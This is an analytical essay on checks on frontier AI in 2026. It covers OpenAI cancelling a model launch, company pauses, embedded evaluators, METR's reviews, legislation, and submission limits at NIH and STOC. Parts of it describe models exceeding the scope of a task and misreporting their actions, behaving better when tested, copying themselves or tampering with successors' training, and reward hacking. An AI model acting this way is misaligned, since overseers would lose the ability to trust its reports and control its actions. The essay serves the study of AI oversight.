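OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. The model would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had dropped the launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

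Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The two faults are worse together. A supervisor can undo the damage when an agent exceeds its instructions and reports this honestly, but may never find out if the agent also misreports what it did. A product that needs less human help also gives people fewer other chances to notice.

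OpenAI had the test results, the authority to cancel the release and enough time to do so. But it was not independent, because it set the standard, ran the tests and stood to earn money from the release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not make such decisions about a potentially dangerous product. A company that sets its own standard can also lower it, and outsiders might not notice. Transferring the authority to a regulator would help only if the regulator also saw the test results.

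In November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The changes it made in the meantime matter more than the length of the delay. Jain's comparison with the predecessor shows the direction of the difference but not its size. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, an outsider would want the scores of all three models on the same two evaluations, and preferably on a third that nobody had used while working on the fix.

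The further test matters because developers can fail, adjust and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a serious fault has a 30 percent chance of passing the tests anyway. If a company tests three versions without removing the fault, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, or 66 percent.

A pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, unless the company can show what it changed between attempts. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so failing an honesty test is usually more informative than passing one.

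### Use inside the company

If a company decides not to release a model, customers can't use it, but employees still may, including to build the next model. At Anthropic, AI already leads about a quarter of the research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release comes too late for some of the most severe risks. For example, a misaligned model could set up copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

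Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to this argument. It claims that models with known or situation-dependent misalignment are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. If so, a release gate covers the less dangerous of the two routes. The gate is much better suited to preventing misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack normally needs access to a released model.

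OpenAI has a separate check on internal use. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused internal activities that did not meet new security requirements, after tests could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. A shelved model may therefore still be restricted inside OpenAI. But the September announcement concerned the launch, and calling off a launch does not in itself restrict what employees do.

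Anthropic's report also describes a review before internal deployment. Nathan Calvin, an advocate who scrutinises AI companies, complained that a second safety framework Anthropic had written contained no binding provisions on internal use. In an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. That defence is reasonable while nobody knows which tests will matter next year, but the same flexibility lets Anthropic change a condition when it becomes inconvenient.

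OpenAI has stopped work even earlier, pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and tighten its alignment thresholds. It then resumed smaller experiments but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It restarted one large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

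According to Apollo Research, testing before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the incident arose much earlier in development. The pause came at the right stage to prevent a repeat, though it took an incident to prompt it. The bird flu reviewers of 2011 had no such chance to act early, because the viruses already existed when they saw the papers.

### Anthropic's six weeks

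On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. It had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company could then meet, and it wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a stolen copy.

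*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay in pretraining very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A commenter on the post pointed to another sacrifice: Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

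This stop comes before the model exists, so it restricts both internal use and release. It resembles a funder's decision to withhold a grant until a laboratory is secure, except that Anthropic is both funder and laboratory. Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun, so outsiders could not comment on the decision beforehand. They would also need to know the new standard to check in January whether the company had met it or had decided to stop waiting without meeting it.

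The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Its median estimate was a delay of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group considers the essay overall a step in the right direction but thinks it does not go far enough.

A delay at one stage can delay the final model by much less, because other work continues. Anthropic's smaller-scale research did not stop. Suppose the next model needs both a pretraining run that would finish on 1 March and a new training method that will be ready on 1 April. Delaying the run by six weeks moves its end to 12 April, so the model arrives only 11 days late. If a competitor builds a dangerous model first, the delay does not change when such a model first exists.

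The forecasters favour a much longer slowdown, and their estimate comes from a model rather than from observation. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only part of what the delay was for. Six weeks of security work could succeed in preventing the theft of the weights without delaying any AI capability.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risks very small and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that the United States should therefore pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right, no single company could stop for long enough.

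### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. It is the only November measure aimed directly at using a finished model to build the next one, which a release gate does not restrict.

The two-week wait sets research back by less than two weeks, because researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster (an invented figure), 14 days of work with the old model would equal about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back about 2.3 days. A bigger jump between models would increase the setback, but it would also make the wait more useful, since people would know less about how the new model behaves.

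The fourteen-day wait would give a prepared team enough time to run a set of tests and read the worst results. Unlike a gate, though, the wait can end on schedule whatever anyone has found. To make it an effective check, Anthropic would need to say who can extend it and on what grounds.

Amodei has suggested that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He would combine this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. These rules would be considerably stricter than those Anthropic has adopted for itself, though a company that was the only one to wait 90 days would presumably fall behind its competitors.

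### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested AI models near the end of development, with whatever access the company chose to give. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look at training, internal use and the staff's own safety tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that studied the acceleration of Anthropic's research, was getting access similar to an employee's. The company compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

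The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assignments differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal use and whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning.

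Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This could be unusually valuable because the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra rested on internal evaluations, and a fault in those would affect every later decision that used them.

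| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff with company equipment and workspace | A scope agreed separately with each organisation, in a secure on-site environment |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
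| Power to stop work | Advice only; Anthropic decides | Advice only; OpenAI decides |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge but praises the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller. OpenAI also works with four organisations that use different methods, and together they may find more than six people from a single organisation would. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

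METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both. Transluce and Apollo Research reduce this risk at OpenAI because they ask different questions.

Redaction can remove more than the word "narrow" suggests. The November assessment of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk but not most of the key evidence. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". This is a legitimate reason, since a safety review should not help competitors move faster.

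The drawback is that readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR secured the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has an agreement with OpenAI that lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights cannot replace the evidence, but they help keep readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

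Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Redaction makes tests particularly hard to repeat. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat them inside the company, which is a reason to let in more than one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

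An earlier review shows what an outsider can contribute with only a document. In August, Anthropic published its Risk Report, claiming that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the older terms that applied, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

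Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

When an evaluation finds that a model poses low risk, the reason matters as much as the finding. Safeguards that keep the risk low may continue to do so for a somewhat stronger model. But if the risk is low because the model's capabilities are weak, the finding will stop holding as capabilities grow, and companies are working hard to increase them. Similarly, if a commander approves a strike because the street is empty at night, that reason no longer applies when someone moves the attack to noon.

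The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and no way to tell. Outside review was useful here because the public learned how the withheld examples had changed the reviewers' assessment, even though it still cannot see them.

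However, the reviewers relied on evidence that Anthropic's staff had selected and written up, much as NATO's target validators rely on the analysts' file, and did not investigate independently. They could find weak arguments in that evidence, but they could not discover an incident that nobody had recorded.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a second review, in November, drew on METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, during which METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews. The nonprofit took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning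 threshold for automated research in July.

An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it early. METR gave its opinion nearly four months after the date it concerned, and the company decides whether its models have crossed the threshold. An evaluator who disagrees can say so publicly but cannot trigger any precautions tied to the threshold.

### A lawyer's advice and an evaluator's advice

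Military legal advisers also lack a veto, but an adviser and a commander can together form one effective check because the advice comes before the attack.

METR is in some ways better placed than such a lawyer. It is outside the company's chain of command and can publish its disagreement, whereas legal advice on a target usually stays secret. A company may also change its behaviour to avoid a critical report. But an evaluator who depends on a company for access might hesitate to criticise it. METR's willingness to call the risk report inadequate is some evidence against such hesitation, at least so far.

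Outside evaluation differs from legal review of military targets mainly in timing and duty. Both METR reviews came when the July models had already existed for months, too late to advise on whether to start using them. A commander who ignores a lawyer's doubts may breach the duty to verify a target, while a chief executive who ignores an evaluator mostly risks bad publicity.

A company could fix the timing itself by promising not to use a new model for research until the evaluators had reported and a named executive had answered their objections in writing. The executive would still make the decision, as a commander does, but only after hearing the advice. METR's 11-week study would not fit into Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it would fit into the 90 days at the top of Amodei's suggested range. Embedded evaluators could also start during training, leaving only the last tests for the waiting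 period.

### Legal powers to block a model

Such a promise would still be voluntary. American state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In Europe, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power concerns models on the market.

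Three major proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law on 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, a much stricter standard. By the time officials could prove that about a model already in use inside a company, they might have very little time to stop it.

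## Funders and conferences: limits on a growing volume of submissions

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own models and decide when to release them. Most scientists depend on an outside funder to pay for a project and on a conference or journal to publish the results. AI has made proposals and papers much easier to write, so some funders and conferences now limit how many they will consider from one person.

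### Six applications a year

The National Institutes of Health announced a limit on grant applications in July 2025. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Since late September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per investigator per calendar year. Renewals, revisions and resubmissions count towards the six, but training grants and conference grants do not.

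Under the same notice, NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's own idea if AI has "substantially developed" it or even a section of it. Researchers may still use AI for limited help. The agency uses software to detect AI-written text. If it finds some after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry, disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

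The cap is easy to enforce because officials only have to count names. The originality rule is much harder to enforce because it concerns where the ideas came from, while software may only recognise a language model's style. The software could miss a researcher who got an idea from a model and wrote it up by hand, yet flag one who had an original idea but let a model write the background section. It could also flag applications that people wrote entirely themselves. If it flagged 1 percent of 30,000 such applications, 300 applicants would have to defend their own work.

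A cap also limits total volume less than the 40 applications might suggest. NIH said that relatively few investigators average more than six a year. Suppose that 990 investigators submit two applications each and ten submit 20 each, for a total of 2,180. A cap of six removes 140 of them, or about 6 percent, leaving 2,040. If AI then makes writing easier and each of the 990 submits a third application, the total rises to 3,030 with every investigator still within the cap.

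Something like this may have happened. A year later, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round. NIH had already received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, before the small-business deadlines. The notice doesn't mention the cap or attribute the increase to AI. Researchers had other reasons to apply more often. The number of awards fell in the 2025 fiscal year and again in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), and people who fail to get a grant tend to try again. The cap may have prevented a larger increase, but nobody has published an estimate.

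NIH review committees are also discussing a smaller share of applications. They normally discuss about half. NIH first reduced the share to clear the backlog from the government shutdown of autumn 2025, then kept it lower because of the volume of applications. For the January round, most committees will discuss only 30 to 35 percent. If all committees did so, they would discuss roughly 10,500 to 12,250 of the 35,000 applications instead of 17,500. Three reviewers still write a critique of every application, and applications in the middle third can win funding without any discussion.

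That saves time where it probably does the least harm, since the weakest applications seldom need a meeting. But discussion lets reviewers learn that they have misread something, as some researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had. Applications in the middle third now lose that chance of correction.

### A limit on what reviewers read

According to Huiberts in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Germany's main research funder (the DFG) and the Dutch funder NWO judge applicants' records by the few publications each applicant may attach. The European Research Council considers up to ten.

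The DFG's rule does not stop anyone from applying, so it would not have prevented the 40 applications. It reduces the reward for producing papers in bulk, because someone with 40 quick papers can show the reviewers no more of them than someone with three good ones. The two rules would work well together because NIH's limits the number of applications directly, while the DFG's makes a long publication list less useful, which could gradually reduce the number of papers people want to write.

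### What a refusal still prevents

Funders have always had power mainly because most research is too expensive to do without a grant. That is still true of clinical trials and research on animal colonies, but much less true of research that runs entirely on computers. The agents that searched for alignment methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, a university researcher whose grant application fails could pay for 48 hours of work, or $192, out of a travel budget.

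The number of applications is also a poor measure of how much research a funder is approving. One proposal to "find training methods that reduce deception" could cover hundreds of experiments, most of which the agents would choose after the proposal was funded.

The funder can still set conditions that apply to every experiment, however many there are. It could require the team to choose its measures in advance, keep complete logs, and have an outsider plant errors to see whether the reviewers notice. It could also pay for checking, which has become the scarce part of research. A funder that split a grant equally between running studies and checking them would influence the quality of the results more than one that only chose between topics.

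None of this applies to a company that pays for its own research. A company that builds AI models may not need a public grant, so a funder would have nothing to withhold. American biosecurity policy has the same gap.

### The STOC 2027 rules

In theoretical computer science, conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields. They select the best papers, and researchers get jobs partly based on those selections. One of the most prestigious conferences is the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), whose 2027 committee has 99 researchers.

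STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the committee's main worry: AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The committee expected too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers from people unfamiliar with the field's standards, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. After long arguments, it voted for five changes and called them experiments:

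1. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
2. Reviewers can see the authors' names.
3. All submitted papers are public.
4. An author must explain each paper in a video.
5. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and should disclose how they used it.

STOC's call for submissions requires all authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper. The committee may also reject a paper without a full review if the writing is too hard to follow.

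The cap is looser than it sounds. STOC's public list had 1,665 papers in early November, and 333 people, each working alone, could have written them all within the cap.

The size of that increase depends on what the committee meant when it wrote that the 2025 and 2026 conferences "had ~800 submissions". It almost certainly meant 800 each, not 800 altogether. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50 and 66 percent, and the committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for STOC. A 50 percent increase on 800 gives exactly 1,200. If 800 were the total for both years, the committee would have been predicting that submissions would at least triple.

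Submissions roughly doubled and slightly exceeded the committee's range despite the cap. The final number may be lower, because papers without a video uploaded by 16 November would count as withdrawn. If every paper needs three reviews, a committee of 99 would have to arrange about 50 reviews per member, compared with 24 for 800 papers. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but they come from the same small field.

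In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow accepted the reason for the cap but worried about students. If a busy supervisor has already reached the limit of five papers, a sixth student cannot submit a joint paper. The computer vision conference CVPR has a much higher limit of 25 papers per author, but its new quota for 2027 seems better designed. Each author may submit only one paper on which nobody has the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer. Any further papers must include someone who does, so the supply of potential reviewers grows with the number of submissions. This disadvantages newcomers, who may have several good papers and no experienced co-author.

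### What a video can show

STOC's most original rule is its video requirement. The *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. At least one author must personally give the talk on screen. Authors may use AI to help with the slides. They may not use the video to correct a mistake in the paper or supply a missing proof.

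Watching all of the videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. That is manageable for a test of whether anybody understands each paper. But reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and the committee expects them to do so mainly when they suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors cannot explain.

The video is weaker than a comprehension audit because nobody asks questions. An author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and avoid whatever they have not understood. Fortnow thinks viewers would probably notice such a script. A ten-minute call with two unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for, though arranging 1,665 calls would be a lot of work. The video also requires only one author to speak, so the others may understand much less.

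STOC is also unclear about how much the talk counts. It says the paper remains the main thing under review, but its instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Fortnow worried that judging papers by their videos would hurt non-native English speakers and make unconscious bias worse. The instructions say that production quality does not matter, which helps a little. It would be fairer if reviewers who saw a bad talk questioned the authors and let them answer before rejecting the paper.

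FOCS, STOC's sister conference, has not yet decided whether to adopt similar rules. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks researchers about such rules for FOCS 2027, including whether a paper with a strong result should be rejected if nobody can understand it. The survey is open until 4 January.

### Volume, understanding and correctness

These rules address three separate problems, and success with one can leave the others untouched.

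| Purpose | Examples | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Rationing volume | Six applications at NIH, five papers at STOC, CVPR's quotas | Bad work from people who stay under the limit, and growth in the number of people |
| Testing understanding | STOC's video, questions at a job interview | A mistake that the author sincerely believes |
| Checking correctness | Referees, AI reviewers, machine-checked proofs | A correct result that nobody can explain or use |

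A cap can help the other two by leaving reviewers more time for each paper, but only if the total number of submissions falls. It has also become more common for authors not to understand their own correct results. A mathematician who had spent a year on a proof usually understood it, so a referee who found the proof correct could assume the author understood it. With AI, an author may have a correct proof and almost no idea how it works.

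Mathematicians have an unusually strong test of correctness. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language and the program checks every step. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Gasarch (2026) raises this point in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, while noting Lean's good track record. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October concluded that formal proof should supplement existing practice rather than replace it, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Most other sciences have no comparable test, because no program can check whether a survey asked the right people or a benchmark measures honesty.

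### Disclosure

STOC asks authors and reviewers to describe how they used AI. Gasarch (2026) asked in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* what anyone is supposed to do with this information. As he understands it, the disclosure will not count against a paper, and referees should look for mistakes whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Disclosures may be most useful for preventing shared errors. A committee member who learns from them that an author and a reviewer relied on the same model can ask for a second check, either with a different model or by hand. STOC has not said it will use disclosures this way. They work only if people tell the truth, and people have less reason to do so once disclosure affects their careers. That is a good reason to keep disclosures out of the decision on the paper.

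Other conferences are also moving from prohibition to disclosure. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from papers for 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and remain responsible for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). NIH still relies on prohibition. The difference is partly reasonable, because a funder pays for a researcher's future judgement, while a conference can examine a finished result. But a ban that depends on detection software mostly catches people who are careless about hiding their use of AI, and it gives honest people a reason not to disclose it.

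### AI help for reviewers

If AI increases the number of papers, it could also help review them. The largest early test was at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checked human reviews for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and suggested improvements. More than 20,000 randomly selected reviews were eligible for feedback, which reviewers could ignore. Automated checks blocked suggestions that seemed unreliable.

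About 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback changed their reviews. They adopted more than 12,000 suggestions and added 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the reviewers had been selected for feedback.

The random selection makes the result about discussions fairly convincing. The 80 words are weaker evidence of an effect on reviewers in general, because they come only from people who chose to revise. More importantly, clearer and longer reviews may not be more accurate. Testing accuracy would have required papers with known mistakes.

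AI has done less well at judging research than at improving a person's review, which is an easier task. The best model in *TASTE* barely beat guessing, and the automatic reviewer that Pal and Mueller studied hardly distinguished between papers. Both tests concerned research whose value is a matter of judgement. AI is better suited to checking proofs. Fortnow reports that recent models have become much better at this, which could free committee members to consider whether a paper matters.

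Confidentiality used to be an obstacle. When STOC offered authors optional AI feedback before the deadline for its 2026 conference, it had to promise not to store their papers or train models on them. Making submissions public removes most of that problem for 2027. ICLR needs some kind of help because its submissions grew, by STOC's figures, from about 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Even if only a third of the 2027 papers deserve a careful reading, that is as many as ICLR received in total for 2026.

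### Three papers for a job

Researchers write a lot of papers partly because employers count them. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count" and reports a proposal by a group of theory faculty to change this. Candidates would choose at most three of their works from July 2026 onward for hiring committees to consider, along with any number of earlier works. Committees would also test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand these works, for example by asking for a blackboard talk.

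The proposal combines rationing with a test of understanding, and its test is better than STOC's because the committee can interrupt. It is also practical, since a department interviews a few people rather than 1,665. It would do little to check correctness, but candidates who have to defend three papers have a strong reason to get them right.

It could reduce the number of papers submitted, whereas a conference can only reject them. The effect depends on how many departments join in. If half of them go on counting papers, a student who wants a job will probably keep writing as many as possible. The July date also favours people who already had long publication lists, because their earlier work still counts in full. That seems hard to avoid in a transition, and it will matter less each year.

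### Results that never go through review

These limits apply to people who want a grant, a conference talk or an academic job. An AI company with an important result may want none of them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 mathematical results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with Lean certificates, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for much of her career, and she found the paper proving it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help.

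There was some human oversight, since OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians. But no rule about volume applied. A paper written like that might well have failed STOC's clarity requirement, although the theorem is far more important than most of what the conference accepts.

Others have done the same. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own later that day. A conference with a November deadline and February decisions is too slow to influence such releases.

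People can still study such results afterwards. When OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October, it arranged for three leading experts to verify and study the proof. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), within about a day they had set up a public site for discussion and papers, and two other researchers had posted proofs designed to be simpler. This was faster and probably more thorough than an ordinary review. But the result got this attention because it was famous, and the 300th item on a list of 372 may wait much longer for a reader.

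STOC's rules now make every submission public from the start, so the committee can no longer keep a result from spreading by rejecting the paper. It decides only whether to recommend the paper and give its author a place on the programme. This matters little for a theorem, because a wrong proof harms nobody while experts look for the mistake. But a conference should not copy the rule in a field where a study could help someone build a weapon, because publishing such a study before reviewing it would be a serious error.

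The research that most affects the next AI model may never be published. A company can use a better training method the day its agents find it, and it has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. Funders and conferences won't see that work, so any check on it has to happen inside the company or come from a government with the power to inspect the company.
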